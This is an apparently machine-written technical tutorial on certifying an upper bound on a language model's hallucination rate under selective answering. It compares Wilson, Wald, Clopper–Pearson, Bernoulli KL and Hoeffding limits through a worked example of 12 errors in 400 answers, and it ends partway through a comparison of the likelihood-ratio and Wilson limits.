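# Certifying a target hallucination rate on a validation set with Wilson limits and Bernoulli KL bounds

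## The answering gate, the hallucination rate and the claim to be certified

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. One common remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a rule that shows an answer only when some measure of confidence is high enough, and otherwise replies with something like "I don't know". This is called selective prediction, selective answering or abstention. It reduces the number of wrong answers that people see, but an operator often wants to promise something more definite, for instance that at most 5% of the answers the system gives are wrong. To support the promise, the operator runs the system on questions whose correct answers are known, counts the errors, and adds a margin for chance. The Wilson limit calculates this margin using a normal approximation, while other limits use exact binomial probabilities or the Bernoulli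 KL divergence, which measures how far apart two yes/no probabilities are. The same divergence is also used, separately, to estimate how much information a model needs before it should answer a single question.

### From a question to an answer or an abstention

The model receives a question and produces an answer. A second procedure attaches a score to that answer, and a higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be right. The score may come from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, from the agreement among several answers to the same question, or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The answering gate compares the score with a threshold. If the score passes, the gate gives the answer; if not, it abstains. The share of all questions that the gate answers is the answer rate. (Many papers call it coverage. Statisticians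 use that word for the probability that a confidence limit or interval contains the true value, and below it has only that meaning.)

Counting errors requires a yes/no label for every answer. In multiple-choice questions, the chosen option either matches the key or does not. Free text needs a criterion, such as enough shared words with a reference answer or a judgement that the two mean the same thing. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) requires the operator to fix this rule before calibration and not change it afterwards. An operator who could relax the rule after reading the wrong answers could relabel some of them as correct. Borderline cases are common enough for this to matter. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, counts "25" as partially correct when the reference answer is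 24.8, but a yes/no test would have to count it as either correct or wrong.

As a worked example, suppose an operator has a validation set of 1,000 labelled questions for setting up the gate. The gate answers 400 of them and abstains on 600, and 12 of the answers are wrong. The operator's target is a hallucination rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence. The example assumes for now that the labels are correct and that the operator wrote down the threshold before looking at any of them. Choosing the threshold from the same labels requires a further correction.

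### Wrong answers out of what?

The hallucination rate is the share of given answers that are wrong, so the denominator excludes abstentions. Here the rate is 12 of 400, or 3.0%. Lin and Dong call it the selection-conditioned error rate, and it is known as selective risk in older work on classifiers.

A second definition divides the same 12 errors by all 1,000 questions, which gives 1.2%. This equals the 3.0% from the first definition multiplied by the 40% answer rate. If the operator's target were 2%, this gate would meet it on the second definition and miss it on the first. Both observed figures are below the actual target of 5%, but the choice of definition still matters. A promise that at most 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer allows 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and if the gate gives only 400 answers, one in eight of them can be wrong. The same distinction arises in *ProbeID* (Chen,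 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks the identity of software tools and abstains when unsure. Their theorem keeps the probability that the system decides and is wrong below δ, and they point out that the error rate among decided cases then has only the weaker bound of δ divided by the probability of deciding.

A published result can fall below a target under one definition of the hallucination rate and above it under another. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a prompting method in which the model lists the information a question needs, rates its own support for each item, and answers only if the average rating is high enough. Across eleven models and 817 questions, the method gave wrong answers to 8.9% of all questions, which Şenol calls the hallucination rate. Of the answers given, about 10.3% were wrong. The first rate is below a 10% target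 and the second is above it. Ordinary step-by-step prompting answered every question, so its error rate was 13.1% under both definitions. Compared with that, the new method cut the error rate by 32% over all questions but by only about 21% among given answers. Şenol reports both quantities and the formula that links them, which many papers do not.

Withholding answers lowers the all-questions rate even if the gate picks them at random. Suppose the operator's gate tossed a coin for each of its 400 answers and withheld half. About 6 errors would remain among about 200 answers. The rate over all questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.6%, while the rate among given answers would stay near 3.0%, as it should, because the coin toss is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the all-questions rate in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention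 Without Learning to Abstain* and compare two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their error rates over all questions are 0.05% and 8%, a ratio of 160. Among given answers they are 1% and 10%. Even that comparison is not quite fair to the second model, which might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of, so Zhang and colleagues compare models at equal answer rates.

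There is still a case for the all-questions rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so, as they acknowledge, a system that always abstains has zero loss. This loss never increases as the threshold rises, and their calibration theorem depends on that. The rate among given answers can increase if, for example, a stricter threshold removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones from the running case, which changes the rate from 12 in 400 to 12 in 380. An operator who pays a fixed cost per wrong answer and handles a fixed number of questions may also care more about the total. But a user with an answer on the screen wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and for that only the given answers count. A report should then give the answer rate beside the hallucination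 rate, because a gate can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing.

Jackson and colleagues use a third denominator. They define the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not have the right answer. In the running case, the rate would be 12 out of 612, or 2.0%. On their benchmark, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% by this measure and answered 39% of questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Comparing a published hallucination rate with a target therefore requires knowing its denominator. The Inspect Evals page for *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a widely used factual quiz, avoids the problem by reporting the shares of all questions that were right, wrong and not attempted, along with the share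 of attempts that were right.

### The certificate

The gate's true hallucination rate, R, is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the gate gives it, for a new question from the same source as the validation questions. Nobody observes R. The operator chooses a target rate h*, the highest acceptable hallucination rate, and δ, the accepted probability of certifying falsely. In the running case, h* is 5% and δ is 0.05.

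A certificate is the claim that R ≤ h*, made by a procedure with the following property. Whatever the true R may be,

P(the procedure issues the claim, and R > h*) ≤ δ.

The probability is over the draw of the labelled questions, because the gate and R are fixed and only the sample is random. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general definition, under which control of the risk can fail only if the operator draws a bad calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv had already used this format in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) for image classifiers that may decline to classify. There, the user supplies a risk target and a δ, and an algorithm searches for a suitable threshold.

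The procedure may also issue no certificate. This is not evidence that the gate is bad, since the sample may have been too small. A gate that never answers gets no certificate either, because R is undefined when no answers are given.

A certificate of "5% at 95% confidence" does not imply that any one answer is 95% likely to be right. R is an average over all the answers the gate lets through. Suppose 360 of the 400 answers concern easy topics with an error probability of 1%, and the other 40 concern an obscure topic with an error probability of 30%. The average is 3.9%, which is below the target, but a user who asks about the obscure topic still has a 30% chance of a wrong answer. The 95% is the confidence level of the certification procedure, and raising it to 99% by setting δ to 0.01 would not change any answer's chance of being wrong.

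The 3% is the hallucination rate observed in 400 answers, and the certificate does not establish it as the true rate. True rates of 2.5% or 4% would both produce counts near 12 hallucinations quite often.

The 95% confidence level limits how often a gate that misses the target is certified, not the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose an operator tests only gates with a true rate of 6%, above the target. A valid procedure will certify at most 5% of them, but every certificate it issues will be false. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, warn that their own guarantee does not supply "confidence conditional on passing", and the warning applies here too.

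Some published guarantees, such as the basic result of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, bound the *average* risk over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Even if that average is 5%, some calibration sets can produce a much worse gate, and an operator has only one calibration set. Markov's inequality turns the average into a weak high-probability statement: with an average of α, the risk reaches α/δ or more with probability at most δ. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the ratio is 1, so the operator learns nothing. For this reason, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give better high-probability versions.

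### Why the number of wrong answers is binomial

The simplest model of chance that connects the count of 12 with the unknown R is the Bernoulli trial, an event with two outcomes and a fixed probability, such as a toss of a biased coin. The number of heads in n independent tosses follows the binomial distribution. Each given answer looks like such a toss, with probability R of being wrong. But n was not fixed in advance here. The gate answered 400 questions in this sample of 1,000 and might have answered 380 or 415 in another sample of the same size.

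Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, deal with this by sorting every question into one of three categories. Let π be the probability that the gate answers a question. For a threshold fixed in advance, each question is

- rejected, with probability 1 − π;
- accepted and right, with probability π(1 − R);
- accepted and wrong, with probability πR.

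With N independent questions, the probability of exactly k wrong answers, n − k right ones and N − n rejections is

[N! / (k! (n−k)! (N−n)!)] · (πR)^k · (π(1−R))^(n−k) · (1−π)^(N−n).

The probability of n accepted questions in total is

[N! / (n! (N−n)!)] · π^n · (1−π)^(N−n).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of k errors given n answers:

[n! / (k! (n−k)!)] · R^k · (1−R)^(n−k).

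This is the binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R. Everything involving π has cancelled, so the operator may treat the 400 as if it had been fixed from the start. The 600 abstentions carry no information about R, so the sample size for certification is 400, not 1,000.

Certification requires two conditions, the first of which is independence. Dong and Shinnou state their assumption as exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information, but their proof uses a stronger condition, independent draws from a single source. If one coin toss decided whether an entire validation set came from an easy source or a hard one, the order of the questions would still carry no information, but the errors would be correlated and the binomial formula would be wrong.

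The second condition is that the threshold does not depend on the labels. If the operator adjusts the threshold until few errors remain, the error probability for the surviving answers is no longer simply R, because the operator selected those answers partly because they happened to be correct. One way to satisfy the condition is to choose the threshold on separate data. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) chooses its thresholds on a tuning split, freezes them, and certifies on an independent split.

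### Why a low observed rate is not enough

The obvious rule, certifying whenever the observed rate is at or below the target, often passes gates that miss the target. With 400 answers and a 5% target, it certifies on 20 errors or fewer. A gate whose true rate is exactly 5% meets the target, and the binomial distribution gives it a 56% chance of passing. A gate at 5.1% misses the target but still passes about 52% of the time, and a gate at 6% passes nearly a quarter of the time. The true rate has to reach about 7.2% before the chance of passing drops to the promised 5% limit on false certification.

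More data does not fix the rule. With 4,000 answers, a gate whose true hallucination rate is exactly 5% still shows an observed rate at or below 5% about 52% of the time. The larger sample makes gates with true rates well above 5% less likely to pass, but a gate just above 5% still passes roughly half the time.

Researchers do tune thresholds this way, often to compare scores rather than to certify anything. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) took the loosest threshold at which the observed hallucination rate among answered questions was no higher than the target, then measured the rate on test questions. For one 8-billion-parameter model on biedical questions, with scores that treat variation in the model's outputs as uncertainty, the test rate stayed well above strict targets. This shows that a threshold can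 meet its target on the calibration data and miss it on new questions. Phillips and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to confident wrong answers, so it does not isolate the effect of sampling luck.

The operator needs an observed rate far enough below 5% that a gate with a true rate above 5% would seldom produce it. A gate with a true rate of exactly 5% gives 12 or fewer wrong answers in 400 only about 3.6% of the time, and a gate with a higher rate does so even less often. A count of 12 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%, while a count of 20 provides hardly any evidence of this.

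## The Wilson score interval and its upper limit

If a gate's true hallucination rate is p, the observed rate in n answers varies around p from sample to sample, with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of √(p(1−p)/n). When n is large and errors are not too rare, the observed rate is roughly normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in about 95% of samples. An operator knows the observed rate but not p, so they test each possible p and keep those that lie within a chosen number of standard errors, z, of the observed rate. These values form the Wilson interval.

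In the running case, the observed rate is 3% on 400 answers. If the true rate p is 4%, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, so the observed rate is about one standard error below p. If p is 6%, the standard error is 1.19 points, and the observed rate is 2.5 standard errors below p. With z = 1.96, the operator keeps 4% in the interval and rejects 6%.

### Solving for the two limits

Write p̂ for the observed rate. The operator keeps p if

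(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n) · p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) · p + p̂² ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives them as

p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign gives the upper limit, called the Wilson limit. *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927) was apparently the first paper to publish the interval. The interval is also called the score interval, after the score test that the operator applies to each p. This score is unrelated to the confidence score in the answering gate.

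The midpoint of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), where k is the number of wrong answers. This is the error rate the operator would get by labelling z² extra answers and finding half of them wrong, so the midpoint is pulled from the observed rate towards 50%. The shift is large in small samples and shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the running case, with z = 1.645, the midpoint is 3.3%.

The Wilson upper limit is at or below the target h* exactly when the observed rate is at least z standard errors below h*, with the standard error calculated at h*, so a certificate does not require solving the quadratic. For 400 answers and a 5% target, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points. With z = 1.645, the observed rate must be at least 1.79 points below 5%, which allows at most 12 wrong answers.

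### The textbook interval

Most introductory courses teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1−p̂)/n).

The Wald calculation differs only in using the observed rate instead of the hypothesised one to compute the standard error. For low error rates, this makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a sample that happens to contain few errors lowers both the estimate and the margin. The standard error is 0.85 percentage points at 3% and 1.09 at 5%, so the Wald calculation places the target 2.3 standard errors above the observed rate, while the Wilson calculation places it 1.8 above.

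With z = 1.645, the upper Wald limit in the running case is 4.40%. At 400 answers the Wald rule would accept up to 13 errors, and a gate with a true rate of 5% produces 13 or fewer 6.1% of the time. One more answer makes things much worse. At 401 answers the rule accepts 14 errors, and the same gate passes 9.7% of the time. (A gate just above 5% passes almost equally often, so these figures are in effect the probability of false certification.)

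The formula breaks down completely if there are no errors. Then p̂ = 0, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. A gate that has given one answer, correctly, would receive a certificate for any target at all. The Wilson condition with p̂ = 0 becomes p² ≤ z² · p(1−p)/n, and solving it gives an upper limit of

z²/(n + z²),

which is positive for every n and falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. After one clean answer, with z = 1.645, it is 73%.

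Larger samples do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true proportion. For a true proportion of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper limit for a sample with exactly one error falls from 0.5006% at 591 trials to 0.4997% at 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one error, and their intervals no longer contain the true proportion at 592 trials. This kind of failure is dangerous for a certificate because the upper limit is below the true rate.

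### One-sided or two-sided?

Two calculations commonly labelled "95%" give different results in the running case because they use different values of z. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 1.72% to 5.17%, so its upper limit exceeds the 5% target and the gate fails. With z = 1.645, the upper limit is 4.75% and the gate passes.

A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error about equally between samples that put the whole interval below the true rate and samples that put it above. A one-sided 95% limit allows the full 5% for samples that put the limit too low. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly state in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that if an equal-tailed interval has confidence 1 − 2α, its upper end alone is a limit with confidence 1 − α. The 5.17% is therefore a 97.5% upper limit. With software that prints only two-sided intervals, the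 95% upper limit is the upper end of the 90% interval, which here runs from 1.88% to 4.75%.

A certificate should use the one-sided limit, because the claim still holds if the gate's true hallucination rate is lower than the observed rate. A two-sided interval reserves half of δ for its lower end, which the decision does not use, so the test becomes stricter than the operator stated. With 400 samples and a 5% target, the upper end of the two-sided interval allows 11 errors, while the one-sided limit allows 12. A gate with a true hallucination rate of 5% makes 11 or fewer errors 1.9% of the time, and 12 or fewer 3.6% of the time. An operator who wants the stricter test can use it, but should then claim 97.5% confidence.

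### When errors are rare

The normal approximation is least accurate when there are few or no errors, which is likely with a good gate. With no errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is at most 5% when n is at least 19z², or 51.4. The operator can therefore certify a 5% target after 52 error-free answers, when the limit is 4.95%. But a gate whose true error rate is 5% gives 52 error-free answers with probability 0.95^52, or 6.9%, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. To keep this probability at or below 5%, the operator would need 59 error-free answers.

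The shortfall comes from approximating a skewed distribution with a symmetrical one. With 52 answers and a true error rate of 5%, the expected number of errors is 2.6. The count can be far above 2.6 but cannot be below zero. The normal curve extends below zero, so it gives an inaccurate probability of exactly zero errors.

Stricter targets do not help. The Wilson formula requires 268 clean answers to certify a 1% target, and a gate with a true hallucination rate of 1% produces them 6.8% of the time. As the target shrinks, this probability approaches e^(−z²), or about 6.7%.

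A larger validation set makes the Wilson rule more reliable, but unevenly. For a 5% target, the rule accepts only a perfect record between 52 and 86 answers, and the chance that a gate with a true rate of 5% achieves one falls from 6.9% to 1.2% over that range. This chance of false certification jumps back to 6.4% at 87 answers, where the rule starts to accept one error, and jumps again, to 6.2%, at 118, where it starts to accept two. The rule first accepts 12 errors at 380 answers, where the chance of false certification is 5.6%. By 400 answers, the number in the running case, it has fallen to 3.6%. The running case is therefore below 5% partly because 400 happens to be a favourable number. Twelve errors in 380 answers would also have passed, but the evidence would have been weaker than the certificate claims.

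### How often the limit covers the true rate

Statisticians have mostly judged the Wilson interval by its two-sided coverage, averaged over many possible true rates. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) is the best-known defence of the interval on these terms. It compares the Wilson interval with the Wald interval and with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and whose coverage never falls below the nominal level. The table gives the average coverage of each nominal 95% interval when every true proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

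| Sample size | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Wilson interval's coverage stays close to 95% even with five observations. The exact interval's coverage is too high at every sample size, and the Wald interval's is too low. At the sample sizes that Agresti and Coull examined, the Wilson interval's coverage was closer to 95% than the exact interval's for more than 90% of the possible proportions.

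They also found that with 100 observations and a true proportion of about 0.2%, the Wilson interval's coverage drops to 83.8%. Larger samples move this dip closer to zero without removing it. The lower limit causes the dip, whereas certification uses the upper limit. A single error in 100 answers gives a lower limit of about 0.18%, so if the true rate is slightly below that, any sample with an error produces an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. The operator then overestimates the hallucination rate, which may prevent certification but cannot produce a false certificate. A mirror-image dip near 100% does affect the upper limit, but a gate with an error rate that high would not pass a 5% target.

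Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others, at sample sizes up to 40. For larger samples they prefer a simpler, related method that Agresti and Coull proposed for the 95% level. It adds two wrong answers and two right ones to the data, then applies the Wald formula. In the running case this gives 14 errors in 404 answers and an upper end of 5.25%, slightly above Wilson's 5.17%. Brown and colleagues also found that in large samples with at least 10 expected errors, the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval can fall to 93.8% for Wilson and 90.5% for Wald.

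These results do not transfer directly to a one-sided limit, because a two-sided interval can miss too often at one end and too seldom at the other while its total miss rate still looks right. Liu and Kott make this point in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* and compare ten one-sided 95% limits at a sample size of 30. Their plots show lower limits, but subtracting a lower limit on the proportion of right answers from one gives an upper limit on the proportion of wrong ones. For that upper limit, the Wilson method tends to be too cautious when errors are rare, though less so than the exact method, and the Wald method tends to give a limit that is too low.

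Liu and Kott prefer two limits that explicitly correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution, their own and one by T. Tony Cai, because both keep coverage close to 95% at almost all true rates. An operator issuing certificates might rank them differently, because their coverage is usually closer to 95% than the Wilson limit's but dips lower. At 30 observations, coverage falls as low as 88% for Cai's limit and 90.1% for Liu and Kott's. For the Wilson upper limit at the same sample size, direct calculation gives a minimum of about 92.5% for true rates below 20%.

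Garthwaite and colleagues plotted the coverage of the one-sided Wilson limit for 20 observations at a nominal 97.5%. Coverage rises with the true rate, then drops suddenly each time the true rate passes one of the values that the limit can take. It is mostly above the nominal level at low true rates and mostly below it at high ones. A calculation for the 95% limit with 400 answers agrees with this at low true rates. Coverage first drops, to 93.3%, at a true rate of 0.67%, but it averages about 97% between there and the next drop at 1.11%.

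### Average coverage or a guarantee

The argument for approximate limits depends on what people want "95% confidence" to mean. Agresti and Coull believe that most practitioners mean a method's long-run success over many problems with different true proportions, not its performance at the least favourable one. On that reading, the exact method requires more data or reports a higher limit than necessary, to protect against a few unfavourable proportions that may never come up. The Wilson formula also fits on one line and needs no special software.

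This seems right for a survey or a research paper, but a certificate by definition must limit false certification at every true rate, not just on average. Average coverage of 95% over all proportions from 0 to 1 mostly reflects error rates that no operator would consider. Agresti and Coull got similar results with proportions concentrated around 10%, but that is still an average, and an operator has one gate with one true rate. Garthwaite and colleagues object that intervals with occasional low coverage do not meet the definition of a confidence interval. They would replace it with a weaker but precise definition, under which average coverage between consecutive drops must never fall below the nominal level. The Wilson method fails even this test, although its average coverage does not fall below the nominal level at low error rates.

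Relying on averages over sample sizes also has a practical problem. Labels cost money, so an operator planning a validation set will look for the smallest number of answers that could earn the certificate. By the Wilson formula, that number is 52 with no errors, 87 with one and 118 with two. False certification is most likely at exactly these sample sizes, so the average understates the risk for an operator who plans this way.

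Brown and colleagues call the exact Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user strictly requires coverage of at least the nominal level. A certificate does require this, and so do some regulators, according to Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Thulin found that in large samples the two-sided exact interval is longer than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, whatever the true proportion and the confidence level. With 400 answers, the difference is a quarter of a percentage point, shared between the two ends. It also shrinks faster than the interval itself, whose length falls only as 1/√n.

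An operator therefore has little reason to accept an approximate guarantee when the result is close. The Wilson limit is useful for a quick check or for reporting uncertainty beside an observed rate, if the operator describes the confidence level as approximate. Before issuing a certificate, the operator can compute the binomial probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors at the target rate. That probability must be at most δ. The running case meets this condition, but 52 clean answers do not.

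## Exact binomial and KL upper limits

The exact binomial test for a 5% target also works for any other rate, and the largest rate it does not reject is an upper confidence limit. Clopper and Pearson introduced this limit in 1934. The KL limit replaces the binomial probability with a simpler upper bound, and Hoeffding's limit simplifies that bound further. Each simplification keeps the guarantee but raises the limit, and in the running case the increase is enough to change the decision.

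### The Clopper–Pearson limit

Let F(k; p) be the probability of k or fewer wrong answers among n when the true rate is p. The Clopper–Pearson limit for k observed errors is the rate p_U that solves

F(k; p_U) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} [n! / (j! (n−j)!)] · p_U^j · (1−p_U)^(n−j) = δ.

F falls steadily as p rises, so there is only one solution. For 12 errors in 400 answers, F is 5.1% at a true rate of 4.80% and 3.6% at 5%. The limit is 4.82%, the rate at which F equals 5%.

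Software does not need to search for this solution. As Thulin notes, p_U is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, here 13 and 388. To see why, draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and count those below p. The count has the same binomial distribution as the number of errors. It is at most k exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is above p, and that number has a beta distribution with these parameters. Thulin also gives an approximation for hand calculation:

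p_U ≈ p̂ + z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n) + [(1 − 2p̂)z² + 2 − p̂]/(3n).

The first two terms are the Wald limit, and the third corrects for skewness and for the error count being a whole number. In the running case the formula gives 4.78%.

### Why the exact limit never under-covers

Suppose the true rate is p. The upper limit computed from k errors is below p exactly when F(k; p) < δ. Let k* be the largest such k. The limit is then below p only if the sample contains k* errors or fewer, which has probability F(k*; p) < δ. If no such k exists, the limit is never below p. This proof uses no approximation and holds for every sample size and true rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems composed of AI agents, gives the corresponding proof for a lower limit.

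The probability of a miss is usually well below δ because the error count is a whole number and F jumps from one count to the next. With 400 answers and a true rate of 5%, k* is 12 and the limit is too low 3.6% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the limit is too low only when there are no errors, which happens 1.8% of the time. Below 0.75%, a miss is impossible because the limit is 0.75% even with no errors. The miss probability comes close to 5% only when the true rate is just above a value the limit can take, such as 4.82%.

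Among upper limits that never fall as the error count rises, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit is the lowest with guaranteed coverage, so a better formula cannot remove this slack. For example, the Wilson limit for 12 errors is 4.75%, slightly below the exact limit. A gate with a true rate of 4.8% makes 12 or fewer errors 5.1% of the time, and the Wilson limit is then 4.75% or less, so it misses the true rate too often. Any other such limit that went below the exact one at any count would also miss too often at some true rate. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the exact limit "essentially, perfectly tight".

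In Thulin's one-sided comparison, the exact limit is higher than good approximate limits by about 1/(2n) on average, half the two-sided difference. An approximate method can lose this advantage if δ is reduced until coverage never falls below 95%. Thulin tested this for two-sided intervals with the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian approximation. For samples of 1,000 to 1,500 observations, the nominal error rate had to fall from 5% to about 4%. The exact interval then needed about 186 fewer observations than the adjusted Jeffreys interval to reach an expected length of four percentage points at a true proportion of one half.

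### The Chernoff bound and the KL limit

The binomial sum has no simple inverse, which makes it awkward in formulas. The Chernoff bound replaces it with a single exponential. Langford's proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity reaches a value c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Let X be the number of errors, let x be a rate below p, and let λ be any positive number. Since e^(−λX) is large when X is small,

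P(X ≤ nx) = P(e^(−λX) ≥ e^(−λnx)) ≤ e^(λnx) · E[e^(−λX)].

The answers are independent, so the mean on the right is a product of n identical factors, one for each answer:

P(X ≤ nx) ≤ [e^(λx) · (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))]^n.

This holds for every λ, so one can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−λ) = x(1−p)/(p(1−x)). With this choice the factor in round brackets becomes (1−p)/(1−x), and the bound becomes

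P(observed rate ≤ x) ≤ [(p/x)^x · ((1−p)/(1−x))^(1−x)]^n = exp(−n · KL(x‖p)),

where

KL(x‖p) = x ln(x/p) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−p))

is the Bernoulli KL divergence. Here it compares an observed rate with a possible true rate.

For an observed rate of 3% and a true rate of 5%, the divergence is 0.00488. Multiplying by 400 gives 1.95, so the bound is e^(−1.95), or 14%. The exact probability is 3.6%, so the bound is valid but about four times too large.

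To get an upper limit, the operator keeps every rate p for which the Chernoff bound is at least δ. This is the same as requiring

n · KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ),

and the largest such p is the KL limit. For δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 3.00. The exact probability never exceeds the Chernoff bound, so any rate that passes the exact test also passes this one. The KL limit is therefore never below the Clopper–Pearson limit, and its coverage is at least as high.

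Bisection finds the KL limit quickly, though no formula gives it directly, because the divergence is zero at p = p̂ and increases steadily above it. In the running case, the operator can start with the range 3% to 10%. At the midpoint, 6.5%, n·KL is 4.98, which is above 3.00, so the limit must lie between 3% and 6.5%. The next midpoint, 4.75%, gives 1.55, which is too low, and the third, 5.625%, gives 3.10, which is slightly too high. Ten halvings reduce the range to less than a hundredth of a percentage point and give a limit of 5.57%.

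Published KL limits use different constants. A two-sided interval needs ln(2/δ), which would raise the upper limit to 5.9%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use ln(√n/δ) in their limit for language-model abstention. With 400 answers, this term is 5.99, twice the one-sided value, and the limit would be 6.9%. The Chernoff bound does not need the extra √n for a single gate fixed in advance.

### Hoeffding's limit and its cost at low rates

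Hoeffding's limit can be written as a formula:

p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

It follows from the KL limit in one step. The derivative of KL(x‖p) with respect to p is (p−x)/(p(1−p)), so the divergence is the integral

KL(x‖p) = ∫ from x to p of (s−x)/(s(1−s)) ds.

The product s(1−s) is at most 1/4, so replacing it with 1/4 makes the integral smaller and gives KL(x‖p) ≥ 2(p−x)², which is Pinsker's inequality for two yes/no probabilities. Substituting this into the condition for the KL limit gives 2n(p−p̂)² ≤ ln(1/δ), and solving for p gives Hoeffding's limit.

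In the running example, the Hoeffding upper limit is 3% plus 6.1 percentage points, or 9.1%. If the true error rate is 5%, Hoeffding's upper bound on the probability of 12 or fewer errors is 73%, while the exact probability is 3.6%.

The loss comes from the 1/4, which is the variance of a fair coin toss. A gate's errors vary much less, with a variance between 0.029 and 0.048 at true rates from 3% to 5%. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) estimate in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that the KL limit's margin is about √(4p̂(1−p̂)) times Hoeffding's. This factor is 0.34 at an observed rate of 3%, but the actual ratio in the running case is 0.42 because the variance increases between 3% and the limit.

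Hoeffding's limit is reasonable for rates near one half. In an example from Langford, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 examples. With a 5% chance of error at each end of the interval, the upper limit is 50% by Hoeffding's method and 47% by the exact one. At low rates, Hoeffding's limit can make certification impossible because its margin depends only on n and δ. A gate with no errors in 400 answers would get a limit of 6.1%, so 400 answers cannot certify a 5% target this way.

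Langford also gives a formula that suits low rates better:

p̂ + √(2p̂ · ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n.

The inequality KL(x‖p) ≥ (p−x)²/(2p) follows from the same integral, because s(1−s) is at most p for s between x and p. In the running case, the resulting upper limit is 6.6%. When there are no errors, its margin shrinks as 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's shrinks only as 1/√n.

Dong and Shinnou offer both Hoeffding's limit and the Clopper–Pearson limit for calibrating an answering gate. They say the exact limit is often less conservative when the gate accepts few answers. With yes/no labels and any sample size, the exact limit is never above the KL limit, which is never above Hoeffding's. A spreadsheet can compute the exact limit, so it hardly matters that Hoeffding's is easier to compute by hand.

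### The likelihood-ratio limit and its relation to Wilson's

An approximate limit based on the likelihood ratio also uses the KL divergence. Given k errors in n answers, the likelihood of a rate p is proportional to p^k (1−p)^(n−k). Dividing the likelihood at the observed rate p̂ by the likelihood at p and taking the logarithm gives n·KL(p̂‖p). In the running case this is 1.95 at p = 5%, so the data are about seven times (e^1.95) as likely at a true rate of 3% as at 5%.

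In large samples, twice this logarithm behaves approximately like the square of a standard normal variable when p is the true rate. The operator can therefore keep the rates above p̂ for which 2n·KL(p̂‖p) ≤ z², or

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ z²/(2n).

With z = 1.645, z²/2 is 1.35, and the limit is 4.62%.

The condition for the Wilson limit has a similar form:

(p̂−p)²/(p(1−p)) ≤ z²/n.

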